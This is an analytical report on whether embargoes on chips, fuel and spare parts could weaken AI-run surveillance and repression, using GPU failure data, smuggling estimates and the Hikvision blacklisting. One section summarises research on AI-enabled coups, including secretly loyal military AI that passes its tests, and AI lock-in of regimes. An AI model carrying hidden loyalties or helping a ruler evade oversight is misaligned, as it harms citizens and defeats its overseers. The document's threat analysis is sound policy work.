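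Both sides expect more hardship, so further inflation figures will not settle the disagreement. Signs of trouble inside the security forces would be much better evidence, such as unpaid policemen in Tehran, patrols that stop for lack of fuel or parts, or officers who refuse an order. By early December the closest sign was Cooper's claim that Iran's allies abroad were being paid late.

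## What would machine-run repression need from abroad?

How much an embargo could weaken a machine police force depends on how many people the machines have replaced and how long they can run without new supplies. Few countries could make all of those supplies themselves.

### The argument that AI could replace a ruler's people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could end this dependence. Even totalitarian states have so far had to limit how badly they harm their security forces and the communities those forces come from, because the forces could overthrow the government or let someone else do so. AI could weaken this restraint by taking over surveillance and eventually the use of force, and it might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

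If AI systems also produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing that output. Kulveit and colleagues compare this income to the oil revenue of rentier states. The government would then not need its citizens for money or enforcement.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of a sudden seizure of power. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The paper argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal to them alone, and that developers could build secret loyalties into military systems that pass the army's tests. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning or hacking. A ruler already in office would need only the first method, and could replace his officers a few at a time while the rest still obeyed him.

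*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that a regime run by sufficiently advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Dictatorships often change when the dictator dies, because his successors want something else. Software does not age, and engineers can copy it exactly and compare the copies to find errors. But the paper assumes an institution strong enough to defend itself against every outside threat. A ruler under sanctions is much weaker, and copying his software would not replace the hardware it runs on.

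These arguments also assume that the machines will obey. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems would not form rival centres of power as officials do, provided somebody successfully controls them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is doubtful for a country whose adversaries control the supply of advanced chips.

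### What surveillance AI does today

Some of the best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial-recognition software helps local police prevent unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the study used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

Police bought more of the software in the quarter after local unrest, so simply comparing places would be misleading, because those with the most software would also have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which police do not control. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more software.

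Increasing the police's stock of AI software by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest by a quarter. Where police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other agencies made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. However, the estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise and was only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the analysis.

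Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and more of their new recruits went to desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers while creating work for people who could interpret its results. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

This is still a long way from automated coercion. Machines would have to go to a dissident's flat, bring him in and guard his cell, while people hid from them, resisted them or broke them. Killing is easier to automate than arresting, because a drone can kill someone it can't detain. A ruler willing to kill many more people might therefore need less capable machines, but he would struggle to run a normal police force with them.

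### Stocks and flows

Machine-run repression needs both stocks, which the ruler buys once and can use until they break, and flows, which the system uses up as it runs. If an embargo cuts off a flow, the system stops when the reserves run out. If it cuts off a stock, the system is unaffected at first, then shrinks as units fail.

The table lists the main supplies and roughly how long each lasts, though hard use would shorten many of these lifetimes. Accelerators are chips built for AI calculations, and most in use are graphics processing units, or GPUs.

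| Supply | Stock or flow | How long it lasts | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Stock | Several years | American firms design most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. China makes its own |
| Cheaper chips in cameras and drones | Stock | Usually as long as the device | Many firms in Asia, Europe and the United States |
| Electricity | Flow | Back-up batteries last minutes or hours, and generators run until their fuel is gone | Usually generated at home, sometimes from imported fuel |
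| Fuel | Flow | Weeks or months in storage | Many oil producers and refiners |
| Drone batteries | Stock that wears out quickly | A few hundred charges | Mainly China |
| Drone motors | Stock that wears out with use | Hundreds of flying hours or more | Mainly China, which also makes most of the magnets |
| Image and heat sensors | Stock | Years, unless damaged | Japan, South Korea, China, the United States and Europe |
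| Software updates | Flow | The system keeps running, but security flaws remain open | The supplier, or local programmers |
| Repair | Flow | Needed after each serious fault | The supplier's engineers, or local technicians with parts |

China could make nearly everything on this list, although its accelerators are weaker than the best foreign ones. Most other countries would have to import most of the equipment. An oil or gas exporter could generate its own electricity, so an embargo would mainly affect its stock of equipment and would work slowly. A country that imports its fuel, as Cuba does, could lose its electricity much sooner.

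Even so, a ruler might need little fuel. Suppose he runs 4,000 accelerators, and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Together they need 5.6 megawatts. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so running them entirely on diesel would take about 36,000 litres a day. That is less than the 50,000 litres a day assumed earlier for Cuba's police vehicles. A ruler who controlled the fuel depots could probably keep his data centre running while most of the country had no power. Cameras and telephone masts would be harder to power, because they are spread across the country and mostly draw on the public grid.

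### How long a fleet lasts without replacements

The simplest way to estimate how fast a stock runs down is to assume that the same share of the surviving units fails every year. The number still working after t years is then

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

N₀ is the initial number of units, λ (lambda) is the yearly loss rate, and e is about 2.718. The fleet loses fewer units each year because fewer remain to fail.

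Suppose a ruler has 10,000 units and needs 4,000 of them to keep control. The table shows how many would still work at loss rates of 9% and 50% a year.

| Years since the last delivery | 9% yearly loss rate | 50% yearly loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9,139 | 6,065 |
| 2 | 8,353 | 3,679 |
| 5 | 6,376 | 821 |
| 10 | 4,066 | 67 |

(At a rate of 50%, the fleet loses only 39% of its units in the first year, because the formula applies the rate continuously to a shrinking fleet.)

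The fleet falls from 10,000 to 4,000 after ln(10,000/4,000)/λ, or 0.916/λ, years. This takes about 10 years when λ is 9% a year and 1.8 years when it is 50%. An embargo on the longer-lasting units would therefore have to hold for about 10 years, which could easily be longer than the government that imposed it stays in office.

To keep 4,000 units working indefinitely, the ruler must smuggle in 360 replacements a year if 9% of the units are lost annually, or 2,000 if 50% are. If the units are accelerators, 360 of them would fill 45 standard eight-GPU servers, which would fit in one lorry.

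Smuggling helps a ruler even if it supplies fewer units than he needs. With 180 replacements a year, half of what he needs, the ruler whose units fail at 9% a year would keep more than 4,000 units for about 15 years instead of 10.

He can also stockpile before the embargo starts. Buying 20,000 units instead of 10,000 would gain him nearly eight more years at 9%, but only about 17 months at 50%. Announcing an embargo on accelerators well in advance may therefore delay its effect by years, though advance notice matters much less for goods that wear out quickly.

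### How often accelerators fail

Most published failure figures come from training, the process of building a new AI model. Thousands of GPUs work in step during training, so one fault can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. That is about one GPU-related interruption a year for every ten GPUs, close to the 9% in the example.

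But most interruptions don't permanently disable a chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten identified GPU faults over 55 days in a cluster of 504 newer Nvidia GPUs. The recommended remedy for each kind of fault was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the machine. Three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job.

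A later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Fewer than a third came from the GPUs' own memory, processors or heat sensors. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults amount to about 3 a year for every 100 GPUs. The same paper gives a higher failure rate for 100,000 GPUs, one every 18 minutes, which is about 29 a year for every 100 GPUs from all causes.

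Surveillance would mostly involve running trained models (inference). Many of these jobs fit on one GPU or a few, so a fault might leave some cameras unwatched for an hour without stopping the rest. A ruler under embargo would mainly need to worry about how many GPUs fail permanently.

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, provides a longer record. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch and found that 4,220, or 22%, had failed by the end of their recorded service. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses the Titan data to justify a loss rate of 30% a year. That rate looks too high, because it implies that 59% of the GPUs would have failed within three years.

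These figures measure different things, so the yearly rates below are only roughly comparable.

| System | What counts as a failure | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | Interruption from a GPU problem | 10% |
| Lablup's cluster | Identified GPU fault | 13% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption from the GPU's own parts | 3% |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | Any failure that stops the job | 29% |

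In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke disputes a common claim by critics of the AI industry that GPUs last three years at most under heavy use. He traces the claim to an anonymous Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor, and points out that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest positions of the Titan supercomputer survived three years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

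Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years, according to Fortune (2026). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip can also become worthless before it breaks if its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. Neither consideration would matter much to a ruler who could not buy newer chips. He would keep the old ones running as long as they worked and he could power them.

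A permanent loss rate of 9% a year is therefore probably too high for a well-cooled data centre that can get repairs, but under an embargo, repairs could become the main problem. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repairs were delayed mainly by the wait for the outside supplier to service the machines. If that supplier stopped coming, some faults that now take a few days to fix would put a machine out of use permanently. Local technicians could learn to do some of this work, but they would still need parts.

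### How often drones are lost

Drones used in war need replacing much sooner than accelerators. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2022 that Ukraine's quadcopters survived an average of about three flights in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion. If a fleet of 10,000 flew once a day and lost a third of its remaining drones each time, about 3,000 would be left after three days.

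Police drones would be lost less often than military drones. Protesters rarely have an army's jamming equipment and air defences, although they can throw stones, use shotguns or cut power to the charging stations. The 50% yearly loss rate in the example is an assumption for drones that people regularly attack, and nobody has measured such a rate for a police force. The true figure could be 10% in a quiet city and several hundred per cent during an uprising, when the ruler would most need the drones. (A yearly rate can exceed 100% because it projects the current pace of losses over a full year.)

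Even if nobody attacked the drones, the need to replace batteries would limit their use. A battery that lasts 300 charges would wear out in under a year of daily flights, or in 100 days if police used it three times a day. Flying 4,000 drones three times a day would take about 14,600 new batteries a year. Batteries are much cheaper than accelerators and easier to buy from ordinary shops, but a smuggler would have to bring in far more of them.

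### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an old unit is no more likely to fail than a new one, which was not true of the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan at first had one failure a week, far fewer than expected and equal to about 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 of its 18,688 single-GPU computers a day, a yearly rate of about 23%. Min and colleagues found that one of the two main kinds of failure was most common at an age of about 3.5 years.

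Suppose 10,000 accelerators fail at 1% a year for three years and at 25% a year after that. About 9,700 would still work after three years, and officials in the country imposing the embargo might reasonably conclude that it had failed. But the fleet would fall to 4,000 after another three and a half years.

Titan's GPUs failed together because they shared a manufacturing defect on the circuit board, not in the processor chips. Nvidia had stopped making that model by then, so at first the laboratory could replace only some of the boards. It eventually obtained about 9,500 replacements with the manufacturer's help. A ruler under embargo would not have that help, and one bad batch could disable a large part of his fleet. He could reduce this risk by buying several models, but his technicians would then have to stock parts for all of them.

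The formula also leaves out repairs made with parts from failed machines. If technicians could build one working unit out of every two that failed, the effective loss rate would fall from 9% to 4.5%, and the fleet would last about 20 years instead of 10. This works best when different parts fail in different units. On Titan the same part kept failing and technicians could not easily repair it, so failed boards would have been a poor source of spares.

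Careful use can make chips last longer. Heat was the main contributor to Titan's failures, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs at the top of the cabinets survived less well than those at the bottom. Shilov, who reported the three-year claim in Tom's Hardware, also reported the Google architect's advice to run GPUs less intensively. A ruler with 10,000 accelerators who needed only 4,000 could store the other 6,000 or run all of them less intensively, though he would have less capacity for new tasks.

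A ruler could also reserve the most reliable chips for the most important work. Titan's managers changed the order in which the scheduling software assigned computers so that large scientific jobs got the newer GPUs more often. In simulations, this gave those jobs a third more hours on reliable GPUs. A security service could run its search for known opponents on its most reliable chips and process routine camera footage later. More efficient software could lower the number of units it needs below 4,000, and opponents who learned to avoid the cameras could raise it.

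Finally, the formula treats each kind of equipment separately, but a camera is useless without power, a network connection and a computer to analyse its pictures. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, storage drives, network switches and cables caused about a tenth of the interruptions. If drone batteries run out in one year and accelerators in ten, the drones stop after one year, though the data centre can still track people for officers to arrest. A sender would therefore do best to look for a part that wears out quickly and has few makers and no easy substitute. Accelerators have few makers but wear out slowly, and batteries, which wear out quickly, are sold almost everywhere.

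## Can a chip embargo disable surveillance and control systems?

Chip embargoes have made chips more expensive and slower to get, but none is known to have shut down a government's surveillance. The countries imposing them mostly wanted to hold back a rival's weapons or its best AI models, so much of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to policing. The closest thing to a direct test began in 2019, when the United States blacklisted Chinese companies that make surveillance cameras and face-recognition software.

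### CoCom and the Soviet Union

From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept common lists of technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. They agreed on the lists through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body that met in Paris until 1994. The lists covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines.

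*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of what CoCom implies for today's controls on China, concludes that the Soviet Union obtained much of the restricted technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents around the world had the job of stealing it. Some Western companies sold it willingly. Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned firm supplied advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's members also asked for thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s.

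The Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The estimate is rough, and the department wanted tighter controls. The study argues that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to keep the country behind, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new method. Managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn the valve and how many times. Chinese companies are far better at absorbing foreign technology, so the study predicts that controls on China will work less well.

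A five-year technology gap matters less to a police force than to an air force, because police only need equipment good enough to use against their own citizens, while an air force has to fight the other side's newest aircraft. The KGB watched Soviet citizens with informers, paper files and tapped telephones, so it could have fallen much further behind Silicon Valley without losing track of many dissidents.

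### Russia pays more

The United States, the European Union and their allies banned chip sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In June the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that global chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90%. Two months later the Royal United Services Institute reported that 27 Russian military systems contained at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies.

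The fall did not last. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. These goods include much besides chips, so the figure is not directly comparable with Raimondo's. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had taken over from direct suppliers.

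In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods had risen by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while prices for the same goods had risen by 9% for other buyers. Russia was therefore paying about 72% more than it would have if its prices had risen at the same rate as other buyers' prices. If that premium applied to everything Russia bought, a 10% fall in spending would mean it received only about half as many goods as before, though the two figures cover different years and somewhat different products.

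Russia nevertheless continued to produce weapons. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had fired in one night contained more than 100,000 foreign components. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such numbers, but its engineers can also examine the wreckage.

There is less evidence of how the embargo affected Russia's police. Reuters reported in March 2023 that face-recognition cameras in Moscow had helped police detain hundreds of protesters, and that the software ran partly on Nvidia and Intel chips. The embargo, then a year old, had not stopped the cameras. This is unsurprising because Moscow had installed most of the system before the war.

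A premium like Russia's would add little to the price of a camera. If a camera costs $100 and its chips account for $10 of that, paying 72% more for the chips raises the price to about $107. The premium matters more for AI servers, because accelerators make up most of their cost.

### Controls on China, and their reversals

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since then:

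| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to slightly slower chips and required licences for exports to 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the faster H200 case by case |
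| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Chinese companies used the gaps between rules to stockpile. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's slower chips for 2023 and 2024. They also bought chip-making machines after Washington announced its controls but before its allies announced theirs. In 2025, the Trump administration reportedly gave up the H20 restriction in return for Chinese minerals, a reason that had little to do with whether the controls were working.

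Before 2026, officials refused licences to export chips like the H200 to China by default. The new policy attaches conditions such as testing in the United States and checks on the customer, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could allow exports of up to a million chips. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

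Beijing may be part of the reason. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip, and the country's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The Chinese government was willing to do without some foreign chips to give its own chipmakers customers.

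Chinese-made accelerators passed half of China's domestic market by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it will still trail Nvidia's best, and that Huawei is also looking for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. A ruler elsewhere who lost access to American accelerators might therefore buy Chinese ones if China could spare them, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has limited how many it can make.

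### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most careful public attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the total from both the supply side and the demand side.

Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or gone to China. The total was nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts faster chips as more than one of Nvidia's H100s. Some allegations are surely wrong, and many shipments never come to light. If 150,000 of these H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 600,000 if investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, or 300,000 if they had found half. Epoch AI thinks the share found could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

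At the receiving end, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells in a year. Both numbers are uncertain, but the result overlaps with the first estimate, which makes both somewhat more credible. Other estimates include those by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank that searched Chinese online marketplaces for banned chips, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

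| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method. Epoch AI's central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

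Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. They acknowledge that customs figures never match exactly and that some of these servers are ordinary. However, the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, points to AI servers. They also believe that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure assumed earlier for a ruler's data centre, that would be about a million chips.

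Smuggling is harder to establish in individual cases. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Even the low estimates of smuggling far exceed what a police force might need. The ruler in the earlier depletion example had to replace 360 accelerators a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so he would have needed about one in every 780 of them. The largest American smuggling case involves about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, or roughly $31,000 each, and smuggled chips can sell for twice the manufacturer's price. At double that price, 360 replacements would cost about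 $22 million a year. A small, isolated state would lack China's trading companies and engineers, so it might well pay more and wait longer.

### The blacklisting of Hikvision

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add 28 Chinese companies and government bodies to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to sell components to anyone on the list. The additions included Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras, according to the security trade magazine SDM (2019). They were a response to the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, in western China. The two companies had won more than $1.2 billion of government surveillance contracts there, including one for face-recognition cameras in almost 1,000 mosques, according to IPVM's *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*.

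Both companies used American parts, including Intel chips in their video recorders and some of their cameras, and Western Digital hard drives. But Hikvision anticipated the listing. Its inventories rose by 70% in 2019 as it stockpiled important components, according to Biometric Update's *Thousands of cameras from banned companies operating in U.S. facilities*. IPVM's *Hikvision Lobbying Against And Preparing For Potential US Sanctions* reports that Ambarella, one of Hikvision's chip suppliers, had already told investors in June that its two biggest Chinese customers were building up stocks. The embargo was also incomplete from the start, since most of Hikvision's American suppliers kept doing business with it within the rules, according to TechCentral.

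Hikvision's sales kept growing. Its revenue was 49.84 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing (Hikvision, 2019, *2018 Annual Report*), and 57.66 billion in 2019 (Hikvision, 2020). In the first half of 2020 revenue rose only 1.45%, falling slightly in China and growing 8.63% abroad (Platonov, 2020, *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020*). The pandemic explains that weak half-year at least as well as the listing does. Revenue had reached 92.5 billion yuan by 2025 and rose another 12.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hangzhou news report *海康威视前三季度净利同比大增近四成* (郑, 2026).

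Some of this growth came from newer businesses such as robots, car electronics and storage, which brought in 32.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If their share was the same in 2025, the rest of the company still had revenue of about 62.5 billion yuan, a quarter more than all of Hikvision had in 2018. Growth has slowed, from 19% in 2018 to an average of about 9% a year since. The listing may have contributed to the slowdown, but so did tighter local government budgets in China and bans on Hikvision cameras in Western public buildings.

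A much stricter embargo then hit HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company and one of the industry's main suppliers. BloombergQuint's *Huawei Is Blocked in U.S., But Its Chips Power Cameras Everywhere* found its chips in many cameras, including some American brands. In 2020 Washington barred factories anywhere from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence. Reuters later reported estimates that HiSilicon's share of the world market for surveillance-camera chips had fallen from 60% in 2018 to 3.9% in 2021. Camera makers bought from other designers in China and Taiwan, and Hikvision's revenue rose by about 28% in 2021.

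This embargo nearly destroyed a supplier's camera business without stopping the cameras. Many companies can design camera chips, and factories can make them with old equipment.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of surveillance, because we cannot tell from it how many cameras Hikvision supplied to the police or whether inferior parts made them less accurate. No one has shown how the listing affected policing in Xinjiang, where the equipment was already in place. The embargo was also far from complete, and a broader one might have hurt more. But Hikvision is still preparing for shortages or higher prices. Its operating cash flow fell by 47% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it spent more on stocking up, according to its quarterly filing, 海康威视's *2026年三季度报告* (2026).

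### Why surveillance needs so little computing

The controls on China are mainly an attempt to slow the training of the best AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while inference only uses them. By a common rule of thumb:

- training takes about 6 × N × D operations
- inference takes about 2 × N operations for each token

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

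Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on this kind of work, so 16,384 of them would take about 67 days to train the model.

Suppose a security service wants the finished model to read every text message in a country of 10 million people. If each person sends 20 messages a day and each message is 50 tokens long, the model has to read 10 billion tokens a day. That takes 8.1 × 10²¹ operations a day, or about 235 H100s. A model with 8 billion parameters would need only five H100s, and would probably still be good enough to pick out messages about a planned demonstration.

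The service would not have to train either model. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish trained models that anyone can download, and sanctioning governments cannot take back copies that have already been downloaded.

Older or weaker chips are also good enough for much of this work. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy the export rules, has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but somewhat faster memory. Phenomenal World points out that this made it very valuable for inference. Face recognition needs even less computing power. The police software that Beraja and colleagues linked to reduced unrest in China dates from 2013 to 2019, before Nvidia sold the A100 or the H100.

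Some surveillance does not need a data centre. Hikvision promotes AI models that run inside the camera or on a computer beside it, so video never has to leave the site, according to company-supplied text in 每经网's *海康威视第三季度 营收、扣非净利增速双双创新高* (2026). An embargo on data-centre chips would not affect these devices.

Installed chips also keep working after sales end, and governments rarely try to prevent their use. On 31 May 2026, the US government issued guidance that genuine data-centre operators did not, until further notice, have to stop using or servicing advanced chips they already had, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

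A more ambitious ruler would be more vulnerable to an embargo. Suppose he wants the large model to act as a case officer for every citizen and write 100,000 tokens of reasoning about each of them every day, a hundred times as many tokens as it would process to read their messages. He would need at least 23,000 H100s, and probably several times more, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads. Replacing the judgement of police officers could therefore require a data centre as large as those used to train leading models. An embargo might prevent that without stopping surveillance that needs fewer chips.

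### What a supplier can switch off

Everything so far assumes that the ruler owns his machines. If he rents them, the supplier can cut him off within minutes.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft began a review and on 25 September, seven weeks after the report, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. But the Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

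Unit 8200 could turn to other companies because Microsoft was acting alone. A government with no alternative provider would have had a harder time. It would also have needed somewhere to store the data, which the Guardian put at thousands of terabytes.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 is an attempt to withdraw rented computing power on a much larger scale. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that issues export rules, wants to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy (BIS 2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

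The rule applies to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and Cuba among the countries affected. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips to such a data centre needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

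The measure reportedly began to affect business within two weeks. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, banks put data-centre loans on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Years of controls on physical chips had not disrupted Chinese companies' supply of rented computing power like this.

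Surveillance computing could still stay below the threshold. Under the rule, computing power is significant above 12 million points on the official performance scale. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would be little use for training a leading model, but the security service in the example needed only a third as many to read every message in the country.

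Suppliers can also withdraw software and repairs. In 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction within months. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that students at Tsinghua University in Beijing told a researcher they could easily get round such limits. Washington has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines in Chinese chip factories. Those machines need regular expert maintenance, so ending that service could do more damage than cutting off software that users can copy.

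A ruler who expected an embargo would avoid renting computing power abroad. He would keep his own servers at home, run models he had already downloaded and accept slower chips. A security service usually does not need the tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips that companies rent to train the best models. The threat of being cut off is therefore greatest for governments that built their systems on foreign clouds because they never expected to fall out with the supplier's government.

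### Location checks and locks inside the chip

Some American legislators want control over chips to continue after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require makers of advanced chips to include a way to verify each chip's location. In November 2026 the Senate was considering a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

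This would help investigators find diverted chips much sooner, but to disable them, the maker would have to add a lock. A 2024 RAND working paper described chips that stop or slow down unless their licence is renewed periodically. If each licence lasted three months, a fleet that now loses perhaps 9% of its chips a year would stop entirely within three months of the last renewal. No export control has ever had such an effect on equipment a ruler already owned.

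Locks would also create dangers. Anyone who stole the codes could disable hospitals and banks that used the same chips, and the government that held the codes could use them to threaten its allies. Buyers are already wary of such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches. Adding them to American chips would give many governments a reason to prefer Huawei's. A ruler planning for an embargo could also buy some of the millions of accelerators already in use, which have no such lock.

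## Have embargoes on fuel and spare parts disabled security forces?

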